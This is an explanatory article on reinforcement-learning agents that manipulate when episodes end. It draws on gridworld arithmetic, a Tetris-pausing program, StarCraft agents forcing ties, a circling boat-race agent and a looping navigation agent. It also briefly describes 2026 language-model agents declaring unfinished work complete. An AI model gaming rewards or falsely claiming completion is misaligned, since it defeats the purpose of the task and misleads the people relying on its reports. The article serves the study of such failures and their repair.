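# Agents That Manipulate When an Episode Ends

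## Episodes, how they end, and why an agent might care

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical score. Much of this training is divided into episodes. An episode is one complete run of a task from a starting state to an end, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze. Training adjusts the agent to raise its score for the run.

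An agent's actions often influence when an episode ends, though designers tend to treat the ending as bookkeeping. Sometimes the easiest way for the agent to get a good score is to manipulate the ending and leave the task undone. Known cases range from 2013, when a program paused Tetris to avoid losing, to 2026, when language-model agents hand in unfinished work as complete. The simplest agents do this without any intention to cheat. Their behavior follows from the arithmetic of scoring, as a very small game can show.

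### A robot on a small board

The game comes from the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in Russell and Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence. A robot stands on a board four squares wide and three high, with a wall filling one square near the middle. It starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square directly below that corner is an exit worth −1. The robot loses 0.04 for each step it spends on any other square. It can try to move up, down, left or right. Eight times in ten it moves in the direction it chose, and one time in ten it slips to each side. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is.

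The number the agent receives at each step is its reward, and the sum of rewards over the episode is its return. A robot that reaches the good exit after ten steps has a return of 1 − 10 × 0.04, or 0.6. Because of the slips, no fixed list of moves is reliable. The obvious one (up, up, right, right, right) reaches the good exit only about 33% of the time. The robot needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every square, and the best policy has the highest expected return. Saying that an agent "prefers" one course of action to another means only that the first has the higher expected return.

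Many tasks also discount future rewards. The designer picks a discount factor g between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward k steps away by g to the power k, so distant rewards count for less. Gao (2021) suggests in the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* that a factor of 0.9 could stand for a 10% chance, at every step, of not reaching the next one. On that reading, a factor of 0.99 describes a run that lasts 100 steps on average. This matches the discounted value of receiving a reward r at every step forever, which is r + gr + g²r + … = r/(1 − g), or 100r when g is 0.99.

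### What ends an episode

The episode boundary is the rule or event that ends an episode, together with whatever decides that it has occurred. On the board, the two exits are terminal states, meaning that the task ends when the robot reaches one and no further reward is possible. The designer wrote that rule into the game, and the game's software checks it after every move.

A time limit, by contrast, is a cut-off imposed from outside (researchers also call it truncation) that stops a run that could have continued. Hahsler, in *MDP*, a notebook of teaching code, programmed the same board with both endings. A run ends when the robot reaches an exit or, failing that, after 100 moves. Hahsler then picked a policy at random and ran it 1,000 times from the start square. Every run scored exactly −4, a penalty of 0.04 for each of 100 moves, because the policy keeps the robot moving among four squares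 on the left of the board, where it can't reach an exit. The score therefore reflects the time limit more than the game, and with a limit of 200 moves it would have been −8.

A time limit can also change what the agent ought to do, if the agent can take it into account. If the robot is on the third square of the bottom row with three steps left, it can reach the good exit only by heading straight up, past the bad one. With 100 steps left, Russell and Norvig point out, it has time to turn left and take the long, safe way round. Without a deadline, the best action in a given square stays the same however long the robot has been playing. Software that records a time-out as a terminal state wrongly teaches the agent that no reward could follow the cut-off.

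In both of these arrangements, something other than the agent determines when the episode ends. Language models that work as agents often have a third arrangement. They run inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, carries out its actions and controls when a run stops. Many harnesses stop the run when the model reports that it has finished. That report is a completion claim, a statement or action by which the agent declares its task done. Unless the harness or a person checks the claim, the agent determines when its own episode ends.

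### When ending beats continuing

Now wall off the good exit, so that the robot has no hope of success. It can wander for ever or leave by the bad exit. Let each step cost c and let leaving cost a penalty P. Wandering for ever returns −c − gc − g²c − …, which comes to −c/(1 − g). Leaving at once returns −P. The agent prefers to leave whenever

P < c/(1 − g).

With a step cost of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted step costs of wandering forever add up to 0.1/0.01, or 10. If the penalty for ending the episode is 1, the agent does better by ending it. The designer would have to raise the penalty above 10 before wandering became the better choice.

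The robot's distance from the exit does not change whether leaving is worthwhile. If the robot takes k steps to get there, its return is −c/(1 − g) + gᵏ(c/(1 − g) − P). The second term is positive exactly when the inequality holds, and it shrinks as k grows. So if leaving is worthwhile, the robot should take the shortest route.

A deadline weakens the incentive because it limits how much reward the robot can lose by wandering. With N steps left, a robot that wanders until the deadline loses c(1 − gᴺ)/(1 − g), which for the numbers above is 0.96 with ten steps left and 1.05 with eleven. A robot that can rely on the deadline therefore keeps wandering if ten or fewer steps remain, and takes the penalty if more remain.

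Leaving early can also be the better choice when the task is not completely hopeless. Suppose each step still gives a reward of -0.1 but now carries a small chance of reaching the good exit on the next step. With the same discount factor, the agent does better by taking the penalty of 1 whenever that chance is below about 4.5%, or one in 22. An agent early in its training, which reaches the goal only by luck, may easily face worse odds than that. Based on its experience so far, it would rate a task it could learn to solve as badly as an impossible one, and if it settles on leaving early, it will not gather the experience that would correct the estimate.

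A positive reward per step causes the opposite problem. If both exits are open again and the robot receives 0.1 per step instead of a penalty, walking around forever is worth +10, while the good exit is worth +1. The agent therefore avoids the good exit as well as the bad one. In both situations, with a steady reward r per step and a discount factor g, an ending worth E is attractive only if E is greater than r/(1 − g). The choice of discount factor alone can determine whether the agent leaves. For example, if an exit is worth 100 and the reward is 1 per step, a factor of 0.5 makes continuing forever worth 2, so the agent leaves. With a factor of 0.999, continuing is worth 1,000, so the agent stays.

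Designers have good reasons to use either positive or negative rewards. Suppose a robot in a maze gets +1 for escaping and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. It scores the same whether it goes straight to the exit or takes a million steps, so the designer adds a penalty for each step to encourage speed. In a classic exercise where a cart must balance a pole, the natural scheme gives +1 for every step the pole stays up. This gives the agent an incentive to prolong the episode, which is what the designer wants because the task is to keep the pole up.

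### Adding a constant to every reward

In a task that never ends, only the differences between rewards affect which policy is best. If the designer adds k to every reward, the return of every policy rises by k/(1 − g), so the best policy stays the same.

In a task with episodes, adding a constant k to the reward at every step changes the return by an amount that depends on the episode's length. Over T steps with discount factor g, that amount is k(1 − gᵀ)/(1 − g), or kT without discounting. If every episode has the same length whatever the agent does, the constant again doesn't change which policy is best. If the agent can influence the length, a positive constant rewards it for prolonging the episode and a negative one penalizes it for doing so.

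Adding 0.2 to every reward, including the one at the exit, completely reverses what the robot with no hope of success does. At −0.1 per step, leaving was worth −1 and staying was worth −10, so it left. After the change, leaving is worth −0.8 and staying is worth +10, so it never leaves, even though the board, the moves and the gaps between the rewards are the same.

The designer's constant can change the ranking of policies because it is not added to the rewards after an episode ends. The usual mathematical convention treats the end as a state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward at every step from then on. If the constant were added to those zeros too, every policy would again gain k/(1 − g) and the ranking would stay the same. Because it is not, the agent weighs each further step of play against a reward of zero. This matters in practice because engineers sometimes subtract the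 average reward from every reward to make learning easier, which is safe in tasks that never end but can change which behaviour is best in episodic ones.

### The price of a step

Russell and Norvig work through the full board with both exits open and no discounting, and vary only the reward for each step on an ordinary square. They publish these ranges:

| Reward per step | What the best policy does |
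|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Heads for the nearest exit, even the one worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortest route to +1 and accepts the risk of slipping into −1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Takes no risk at all of slipping into −1 |
| Above 0 | Avoids both exits for ever |

Six other policies are each best somewhere in the ranges that the table leaves out. The original penalty of 0.04 falls in one of these ranges, where the robot cautiously takes the long way round from the third square of the bottom row.

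Gao lists the best move for each square, which makes the extremes easier to follow. From the start, the bad exit is four moves away and the good one five. When the penalty per step is large enough, the robot heads along the bottom edge towards the bad exit, worth −1, because the extra move and the added exposure to slips would lose more reward than the better exit would gain. When the penalty is close to zero, a robot right beside the bad exit repeatedly pushes left into the wall on its other side. A robot pushing left can slip only up or down, never into the exit, and the penalty is small enough for it to wait until a slip moves it away.

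If the robot can reach the good exit, it gives up on winning only when the penalty for each step is larger than the penalty for the bad exit. If the good exit is walled off and there is no discounting, any step penalty above zero is enough, because the penalties for wandering forever add up to more than any finite exit penalty. Losing a realistic chance of success therefore does far more to cause early endings than a large step penalty does.

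When the reward per step is above zero, the robot's total grows without limit as long as it keeps walking. Russell and Norvig call a policy "proper" if it is guaranteed to reach a terminal state and "improper" if it is not. They note that improper policies can make the standard solution methods fail when rewards are added without discounting, and they consider this a good reason to discount. Discounting makes the sums finite, but it does not make the robot leave. At +0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, walking forever is worth 10, while the exit is worth 1.

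### Four ways to manipulate a boundary

An agent can keep an episode going, and it does so when continuing is worth more than the ending ahead. This happens when each step gives a reward, or when the only ending within reach is a loss the agent has not yet received. If steps carry no penalty, a robot facing a certain reward of −1 gains from any action that delays it.

An agent can also end the episode early, as the robot does when it walks into the bad exit to stop accumulating penalties. The designer meant the exit as a punishment but made its penalty too small relative to the penalties for continuing.

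An agent could also use the end of an episode more subtly, as a restart. The formal return stops when the episode ends, but in practice the software usually puts the agent back at the start, with its position, health or supplies restored. If the agent's score continues across that reset, the agent can benefit from failing. For example, suppose a battery-powered robot collects empty cans, and loses three points whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to carry it home to recharge. If the penalty were close to zero, the robot would do better to keep hunting for cans until its battery ran out than to spend time driving back to the charger.

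Finally, the agent can declare the end itself. Suppose the board robot had a fifth action, announcing that it has reached the good exit, and the game gave a reward of +1 for the announcement without checking the robot's position. The best policy would be to make the announcement on the first move. Military planners work with a similar arrangement. They define an end state, the set of conditions that is supposed to hold when an operation is over, and someone then has to declare that those conditions hold.

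### Exploits and plain incompetence

Reward hacking is the general name for scoring highly on the measure as written while failing at what its designers wanted. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave an early and influential account of it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They imagined an office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it finds no mess. It might switch off its own vision, or cover the mess with something it cannot see through. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for much the same thing. They had collected around 60 examples by then. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it.

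Krakovna and colleagues blame exploits on the task specification, not on a flaw in the learning algorithm. They use "specification" to cover the training environment as well as the reward, so it includes the rule that ends an episode. They also observe that a very good algorithm may find an odd solution that a weaker one would miss. This helps to distinguish exploits from incompetence, because better learning should cure incompetence but tends to make exploits more likely.

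Behaviour alone doesn't show why an agent fails to end an episode. Two of the robots above never leave the board. Hahsler's random robot shuffles about on the left and scores −4, while a sensible policy averages about 0.7, so it is bad at the game. The robot that earns a positive reward for each step also wanders for ever, but no policy could score higher. Telling them apart requires comparing the return the agent gets with the return it would have got by doing the task as intended.

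Some agents are incompetent at the task but still choose the right ending given their reward, such as an agent that takes the bad exit because it never learned to reach the good one. More training or a larger penalty might fix this. Where the outcome is merely surprising, Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to distinguish welcome ingenuity from the unwelcome kind, and that the two lie on a spectrum. The designer's intention has to settle it. For example, putting off the end for as long as possible is what the designer wants from the pole-balancer but not from the board robot.

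## A program that paused Tetris to avoid losing

In 2013 a general game-playing program played the Nintendo version of Tetris, a puzzle game in which the player packs falling pieces into complete rows. It stacked the pieces badly, paused just before the next piece would have ended the game, and never resumed. The programmer Tom Murphy explains how the program worked and what it did in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013). The paper appeared in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2013*, from a humorous workshop at Carnegie Mellon University on April 1. It is full of jokes, but the work is genuine, and Murphy released the source code and videos of the results.

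He wrote two programs, Learnfun and Playfun. Learnfun infers what counts as progress in a game from a short recording of a person playing it. Playfun then searches for button presses that make more of that progress. Neither program contains the rules of any particular game.

### How learnfun infers progress

The Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s games console, has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and each byte holds a number from 0 to 255. Its games usually keep important facts, such as the number of lives left, at fixed places in that memory. Learnfun reads only these bytes and ignores the picture and sound. Murphy made one large simplifying assumption, that winning always makes some number go up.

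A single byte is often not enough to measure progress. Super Mario Bros. keeps the current world in one byte and the level within that world in another. When the player moves from World 1-4 to World 2-1, the level byte drops from 4 to 1 even though the player has advanced. A lexicographic ordering solves this by comparing the bytes the way alphabetical order compares letters, using the second byte only if the first bytes are equal. So (1, 2) comes before (1, 4), which comes before (2, 1).

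Learnfun builds these orderings without any information about what the bytes mean. It compares the memory at successive moments of the recording, finds the bytes that rise at least once and never fall, and picks one at random. It then looks for a second byte that meets the same conditions, considering only the moments when the first byte stayed the same. If the world byte comes first, the level byte qualifies as the second, because it drops only when the world byte rises. Learnfun keeps adding bytes until no more qualify.

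Few useful quantities rise all the time. Mario's position, for example, falls whenever he has to step back from an obstacle. Learnfun therefore generates many orderings: 50 from the whole recording, three from each tenth of it, and others from moments spaced evenly through it. Each ordering serves as one objective, and learnfun gives it a weight. To do so, it lists every value the ordering took during the recording, from lowest to highest, and converts each value to its place in the list, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight is

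place at the end of the recording − place at the start,

or zero if that number is negative. An objective that starts at the bottom of its list and finishes at the top has a weight close to 1. The player's score behaves like this, and so does any internal counter that climbs throughout the recording, however well or badly the person plays.

Learnfun also cuts the person's button presses into what Murphy calls motifs, each ten frames long, or about a sixth of a second. It gives more weight to motifs that occur often in the recording. In many games, the start button gets the player through the opening menus and then pauses the game once play has begun, so a recording that includes those menu presses gives playfun a way to pause.

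### How playfun chooses its moves

Playfun runs the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The emulator can save and restore the exact state of a game, and the same button presses from the same state always have the same result. Playfun can therefore try some presses, read the memory, rewind and try others. This is the "time travel" in the paper's full title.

Playfun keeps 40 possible futures. Each is a sequence of button presses lasting between 50 and 800 frames, or roughly 1 to 13 seconds, and playfun assembles most of them from the motifs. In each round, it takes the first ten frames of every future as a candidate for its next move. It tries each candidate in the emulator, runs all 40 futures from the resulting state, and checks which objectives have risen. Only the futures that improve the objectives count toward a candidate's rating, since the program can avoid the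 others. Playfun plays the highest-rated candidate, then replaces some of the worst futures with new random ones or variations on the best. On Murphy's desktop computer, an hour of computation produced about 16 seconds of play.

This procedure doesn't refer to losing, so the program responds to a loss only through its effect on the numbers in memory. When Mario dies, the memory barely changes until the game sends him back to an earlier point. Murphy notes that playfun can avoid death properly only if its longest futures extend past that reset.

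### The Tetris run

Murphy recorded himself playing Tetris, and about a fifth of the recording was menus, so the motifs included the start button. Playfun began by switching back and forth between the menu and the title screen, and it took several seconds to start a game.

Once the pieces began to fall, the program placed them worse than random play would have. Murphy suggests a reason but does not test it. Placing a piece earns a few points, which "probably looks like progress", so it may have had an incentive to stack pieces as soon as possible instead of packing them tightly.

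As the screen filled up, the program placed pieces slightly more sensibly. Murphy thinks this was probably because some of the futures it searched now reached the end of the game. If so, the improvement came too late to help. The search looked at most 13 seconds ahead, so it could not connect a gap left early in the game with the loss it would contribute to a minute or more later.

Playfun did not complete any rows. When the stack had reached the top of the screen and the next piece was about to end the game, it paused. It did not resume for as long as Murphy let the program run, though he does not say how long that was. He remarks that "the only winning move is not to play", a line from the film *WarGames*, in which a military computer reaches that conclusion about nuclear war. The evidence is a single run, with settings he had tuned on Super Mario Bros.

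### Why a pause can score well

A simplified version of the scoring, with invented weights, shows how pausing could rate higher than losing. Suppose the two objectives are a clock, with a weight of 0.9, and the game score, with a weight of 0.6. An outcome gains the weight of each objective that rises and loses the weight of each one that falls. Suppose also that the clock keeps running during a pause and after the game ends, but that the end of the game resets the score to zero.

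| Outcome | Clock | Game score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a piece safely | rises | rises | 1.5 |
| Pause | rises | unchanged | 0.9 |
| Lose the game | rises | falls | 0.3 |

With these numbers, the program keeps playing as long as it can place another piece safely, because a safe placement is worth more than a pause. Once every placement loses the game, pausing becomes the best move. In the next round the clock rises again and resuming still loses the game, so the program stays paused.

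It is uncertain how closely this matches the real run. Murphy explains how pauses are scored only in his account of another game, Bubble Bobble, where he writes that paused states "probably look like modest progress" because some memory locations continue to advance, such as the music cursor, which marks the game's place in its soundtrack. For Tetris, he reports that some of the learned objectives appear to contain frame counters, which rise smoothly through the whole recording, but he does not identify which bytes rose while the game was paused.

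The program's behavior during development supports the explanation. Murphy sometimes found that the motif for pressing no buttons had crowded out all the others, so every future consisted of waiting. He attributes this to frame counters and the music cursor, which usually make waiting look like an improvement on some objectives. To prevent it, he capped the weight of each motif and always included some completely random futures.

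Waiting in Super Mario Bros. works only until the game's timer runs out and Mario dies. A paused game of Tetris has no time limit, so the program could put off losing for as long as the emulator kept running.

### The pause that helped in Bubble Bobble

In Bubble Bobble, the player controls Bub, a small dinosaur who traps monsters in bubbles and then bursts them. Starting a game takes two presses of the start button, and the second was among the motifs, so playfun could pause this game too. On Bub's last life, with monsters closing in, it paused for about a thousand frames. It then found a promising sequence of inputs at random, resumed the game to carry it out, and killed three monsters in quick succession.

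In a thousand frames, or about 17 seconds of game time, playfun ran about a hundred rounds of search. In each round, it normally replaces five of its worst futures with new ones and another seven with variations on the best. So while the pause kept the monsters still, the program could try about 500 new futures and 700 variations. At the speed Murphy reports for his computer, this would have taken about an hour.

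The pause gave the program time to find a way out, although playfun never calculates the value of extra time. As in Tetris, the program pauses in a given round only if pausing gets the highest rating. In the simplified scoring, a pause is worth 0.9 and a future that kills monsters and raises the game score is worth 1.5, so the program resumes as soon as its search finds such a future. In Tetris, if the next piece really could not be placed anywhere, there was no future that rated higher than pausing. The program had the same settings in both games, but its position in Tetris made the pause permanent instead of a useful delay.

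Playfun went on to reach level 5 of Bubble Bobble, further than the recording it had learned from, which stops at the start of level 4. Murphy ended the run there, partly because the program was pausing so often.

### Removing the button or changing the objective

Repairs for such exploits usually change either what the program is scored on or what it can do. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behavior by AI systems, but they add that the line is fuzzy because rewards and constraints define a task together. For example, a programmer could fix the Tetris exploit by removing the pause button or by giving no credit for the counters that run during a pause.

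Murphy found the pauses annoying and could easily have removed the pause button, but he was reluctant to do so. In Bubble Bobble, Playfun seemed to pause to get rid of bad futures when it had no good ones. It also needed the button to get through the menus. He suggested letting the program skip a turn instead, so that it would press nothing, leave the game exactly where it was, and keep searching. It could then get rid of bad futures without a pause button.

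An option to skip turns would not have solved the problem in Tetris, however. If he had left the start button available, pausing could still have scored better than losing. If he had removed it, the program would have had to play the losing piece or keep skipping turns, and skipping every turn would bring the game no closer to an end than pausing. The option would need a limit on consecutive skips.

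Patashu, a reader of the paper, proposed changing the objective instead. In *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, a thread on a forum for people who use emulators to produce extremely fast or skilful playthroughs (TASVideos), Patashu suggested that the program detect variables that rise whatever the player does and gradually reduce their weight. Patashu also noted that a counter that rises throughout normal play might stop while the character is dying, which would make it informative. The program might not discover this from a recording with few or no deaths.

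In the simplified scoring, reducing the clock's weight to zero gives a pause a score of 0 and a loss a score of −0.6. But playfun doesn't penalize a move for futures that make matters worse, so the loss would also count as 0 and the two moves would tie. The program might then lose the game instead of pausing it, but it would be no better at Tetris.

### What the popular version leaves out

Many people know the case from a single line, such as the description in *How AI Agents Cheat* of a bot that "paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing". The line describes the behavior correctly but suggests that the program had been told to avoid losing. Kotaku Australia's fuller account said that Murphy used high scores to try to teach AI programs to play, which the paper does not support. Learnfun inferred the objectives from the game's memory, and although some of them probably included the Tetris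 score, nobody had chosen the score as the goal.

In the description of his later talk at Strange Loop, a software conference, Murphy explains that one program deduces what "winning" is and a second searches for the button presses that "win" the most. Saying that Playfun learned to pause is therefore also misleading if it means that the program played many games and adjusted to wins and losses, as a reinforcement learning agent might. Playfun does make some adjustments as it plays, giving more weight to motifs that seem to work, but it judges them by the inferred objectives, not by the result of the game.

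The difference affects how quickly an exploit can appear. A reinforcement learning agent usually has to pause by chance and receive a better return for it before training makes pausing more likely. Playfun could find the pause in its first game of Tetris because it could run ahead to the defeat in the emulator, rewind, and compare it with the alternatives. Dharna and colleagues point out more broadly that any system that maximizes an objective can exploit flaws in it. One of their examples is a neural network for turning aerial photographs into maps and back again. It hid details of each photograph in faint patterns on the map so that it could reconstruct the original.

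## Agents that keep an episode open

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind and the games company Blizzard released a version of the strategy game StarCraft II for training and testing AI agents. Their first agents never learned to win, even against the easiest built-in opponent. The most successful one learned to avoid losing by lifting its buildings out of attack range, so the opponent struggled to finish the game before a time limit ended it in a tie.

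### Flying buildings in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and raise armies in real time. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, gave their agents a single reward at the end of each game: +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. They call this "the real reward that we care about". Both sides played the Terrans, a race that can make buildings take off and fly. If a game reached 30 minutes, the episode ended and counted as a tie.

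The agents failed to win despite extensive practice. Vinyals and colleagues tried three neural network designs and ran each one 100 times with different randomly chosen settings. The agents acted about three times a second, so a full 30-minute game took about 5,000 steps. Each run lasted 600 million steps, enough for more than 100,000 such games.

To win, the agent has to take a long series of correct actions to collect resources, put up the right buildings, train an army, find the enemy and destroy everything the enemy owns. If it does most of this and still loses, it receives −1, the same as if it had done nothing. Lifting a building takes only a few commands, and an agent that tries it by chance will sometimes turn a loss into a tie. Training can then reinforce what the agent did in those games, but it has no wins to reinforce.

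### When a tie beats an attack

Suppose that an agent can either attack or hide. If it attacks, it wins with probability p and otherwise loses, so its expected return is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

If it hides, it reaches the tie with probability h and otherwise loses, so its expected return is

h × 0 + (1 − h) × (−1) = h − 1.

Attacking is therefore better only when 2p is greater than h. An agent that can hide successfully 80% of the time should attack only if it would win more than 40% of the time. If hiding always works, the agent needs to win more than half of its attacks. The 2017 agents won no games, so p was close to zero, and almost any chance of reaching the tie made hiding the better choice.

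Discounting strengthens the incentive to hide. With a discount factor of 0.999, a penalty of −1 for losing is worth about −0.37 if the loss comes after 1,000 steps and about −0.007 if it comes after 5,000.

The result also depends on the value of a tie. If a tie scores t instead of 0, hiding is worth h(1 + t) − 1, and attacking is better when 2p is greater than h(1 + t). Scoring a tie as a loss sets t to −1, so attacking is better if it has any chance of winning. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents for playing StarCraft II* (2021) used this rule to measure an agent's performance, counting draws and games unfinished after 60 minutes as losses.

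Using that rule as the training reward would have removed the incentive to hide, but the 2017 agents would not have learned to win from it. An agent that never wins would receive −1 in every game whatever it did, so training would not favor any action over another.

### How later agents learned to win

Two years later, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of human players. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues used the same three rewards for the result of the game (+1, 0 and −1), without discounting, but changed how the agent learned.

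AlphaStar first learned to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The researchers then trained it further on 16,000 games that stronger players had won. Before any reinforcement learning, the resulting agent beat the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat in 96% of games between two players of the same race. Imitation had already made attacking worthwhile, because with p at 0.96, attacking is worth 0.92 and hiding is worth at most 0.

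AlphaStar then trained by reinforcement learning for 44 days in a league of agents, some of them trained to find weaknesses in the others. The training penalized it for straying too far from human play, so that it would keep exploring strategies people use. The finished agents placed above 99.8% of ranked human players.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) says that even with the league there would have been "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without some prior knowledge. A smaller experiment in the research paper supports this. On a scale where a program that never acts rates 0 and the easiest built-in opponent rates 418, an agent trained without human data reached 149, compared with 1,540 when trained with all the human data.

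By September 2026, language models could beat the built-in opponents without any training on StarCraft games. In *JEV-Star*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined a fast model that chooses each action with GPT-6, which sets longer-term goals. The combination won all four games against non-cheating opponents, including two at the highest non-cheating level. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) asked coding agents to write programs that play the game without consulting a language model. GPT-6 Astra's best program won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels, including the three at which the built-in opponent cheats.

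Both projects also produced games that ran to the time limit, or nearly did, for reasons unrelated to the value of a tie. Without GPT-6, the fast model in Ma and colleagues' system reached a 20-minute limit against the second-easiest opponent. It chose to wait in 800 of its 1,020 decisions and never built a second base. The software offered a second base only when the model had enough minerals, and saving them meant turning down cheaper purchases. Nobody had trained the model on game results, so a reward for ties cannot explain what it did. This was a single game, which the researchers recorded as a time limit rather than a win or a tie.

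In one of Huang and Xiao's sessions, a program won after 46,824 of its 48,000 allowed game updates. The coding agent that wrote it replayed the game with extra logging and found that the army was trying to attack but had no record of where the remaining enemy buildings were. The agent added a systematic search of the map, and the program won the retest in 67% fewer updates.

Older programs had the same difficulty. In a yearly contest for programs that play the original StarCraft, 78 of 5,597 games reached a one-hour limit in 2013. Churchill (2013) writes in *2013 AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition Report* that this typically happens only when a program fails to find a beaten opponent's last buildings. A game may therefore run long because the winning side is bad at searching, and the Terran agent in 2017 benefited from a similar weakness in its opponent.

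### Circling for targets in a boat race

Some agents keep an episode open because it continues to give them reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, an agent trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress around it. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and they included the game in an internal set of tests for racing.

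The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could drive in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way, but it still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

A boat that follows the course can collect only the targets along the way, and none after the finish line. In the lagoon, the targets keep reappearing. If one lap of the lagoon takes m steps and earns q points, N steps of circling earn about Nq/m points without discounting. If the whole course earns F points, circling earns more once N is greater than Fm/q. In an invented example where a lap takes 50 steps and earns 30 points, circling overtakes a 1,500-point course after 2,500 steps.

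OpenAI suggested training the agent on human demonstrations, since nearly all people would try to finish the race. It also suggested having people judge the agent's behavior, and thought that a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. A third idea was to infer a sensible goal from many similar games, but OpenAI warned that an agent that learned from racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road never matters much.

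StarCraft's own score creates a similar problem. It rises as a player mines resources and falls as the player loses units or buildings. When Vinyals and colleagues used changes in this score as the reward, most agents just kept their first workers mining and built nothing else. This resembles the boat race but was mostly incompetence, because building more workers would have raised the score further. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports a clearer conflict between the score and winning, in which an agent trying to raise the score could miss its best chance to win by not attacking the enemy base.

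### A navigation agent that kept leaving its goal

In image navigation, an agent in a simulated building receives a photograph and has to find the place where it was taken. The episode ends when the agent chooses a stop action or after 1,000 steps, and the agent succeeds if it stops within one meter of the goal. In *OVRL-v2*, Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) found that their agent could get more reward by repeatedly entering and leaving that one-meter radius than by stopping.

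They were using a reward that other researchers had designed. Let d be the agent's distance from the goal and θ its angle to the goal, in radians, so that a half turn is π, or about 3.14. The reward at each step is

stopping reward + I × (previous θ − current θ) + (previous d − current d) − 0.01.

The stopping reward is 5 for stopping inside the radius, plus 5 more if the agent is facing within 25 degrees of the goal. I is 1 inside the radius and 0 outside. The distance term guides the agent toward the goal, the angle term encourages it to turn the right way once it is close, and the small penalty encourages speed.

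The distance term gives no net reward for a loop. If the agent moves from 1.2 meters away to 0.9, it gains 0.3, and when it returns to 1.2, it loses 0.3. These gains and losses add up to zero over any route that ends at the same distance where it began.

The angle term doesn't cancel in the same way, because it applies only inside the radius. The agent gains reward for turning toward the goal while inside the radius, and loses nothing for turning away while outside it. The repaired reward avoids this by treating the angle as π outside the radius and counting every change in that adjusted angle. The table compares the two rewards for one loop, in which the agent makes a quarter turn toward the goal. To keep the arithmetic simple, the angle in this example changes only when the agent turns.

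| Part of the loop | Distance term | Original angle term | Repaired angle term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the radius, a quarter turn from the goal | +0.30 | 0 | +1.57 |
| Turns to face the goal | 0 | +1.57 | +1.57 |
| Leaves the radius | −0.30 | 0 | −3.14 |
| Turns back outside the radius | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole loop | 0 | +1.57 | 0 |

If the loop takes ten steps, the speed penalty subtracts 0.10, and the agent gains a net 1.47 per loop under the original reward. Stopping correctly is worth 10, so seven loops are worth more than finishing. Looping for all 1,000 steps is worth 147. Discounting may not solve the problem, since looping forever is still worth roughly 15 with a discount factor of 0.99. Under the repaired reward, the agent loses 0.10 per loop.

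Yadav and colleagues base the repair on a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell. Under this theorem, rewards that designers add to guide learning leave the best policy unchanged if each one is the difference between the values of two successive states. The distance term already had this form, but the original angle term did not, because crossing the radius switched it on or off without accounting for the angle at that moment.

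After about 300 million steps of training with the original reward, the agent's training reward rose sharply while its success rate and route efficiency fell. With the repaired reward, both continued to improve. The best version of the agent trained with the original reward succeeded in 76.5% of episodes, compared with 82.0% for the repaired one. On a measure that combines success with route efficiency, the scores were 44.1% and 58.7%. These figures probably understate the harm, because the researchers chose the version of each agent with the highest success rate, which could be one from before the looping was at its worst.

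In a weaker agent, the repair made the routes more efficient but lowered the success rate from 60.6% to 59.9%. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the flaw because it is noticeable only in larger experiments.

### A pedestrian that preferred near misses

A safety test for a factory robot produced a similar loop. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to make a simulated pedestrian collide with a mobile robot, so that engineers could find flaws in the robot's control software. The agent received up to 1 point per step for being close to the moving robot, and between 100 and 200 points for a collision. The run ended when a collision exposed a flaw, when the robot reached its destination, or after 30 seconds.

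The agent often learned to walk in front of the robot, trigger its emergency stop, step away so the robot would restart, and repeat this until time ran out. Since a collision was worth at least 100 points, near misses would have to continue for more than 100 steps to earn more. The agent may have been prolonging the episode to collect more points in total, or may have settled for near misses because it had not learned to cause a collision reliably.

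Huck and colleagues first added a rule that ended the run if the pedestrian stayed near the robot for too long without a collision. This reduced the problem but did not remove it. They then gave a single reward at the end of each run, equal to the highest risk reached at any moment. A second near miss now raised the reward only if it was more dangerous than the first, and they found no further reward hacking in those tests.

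### Avoiding a loss and collecting rewards

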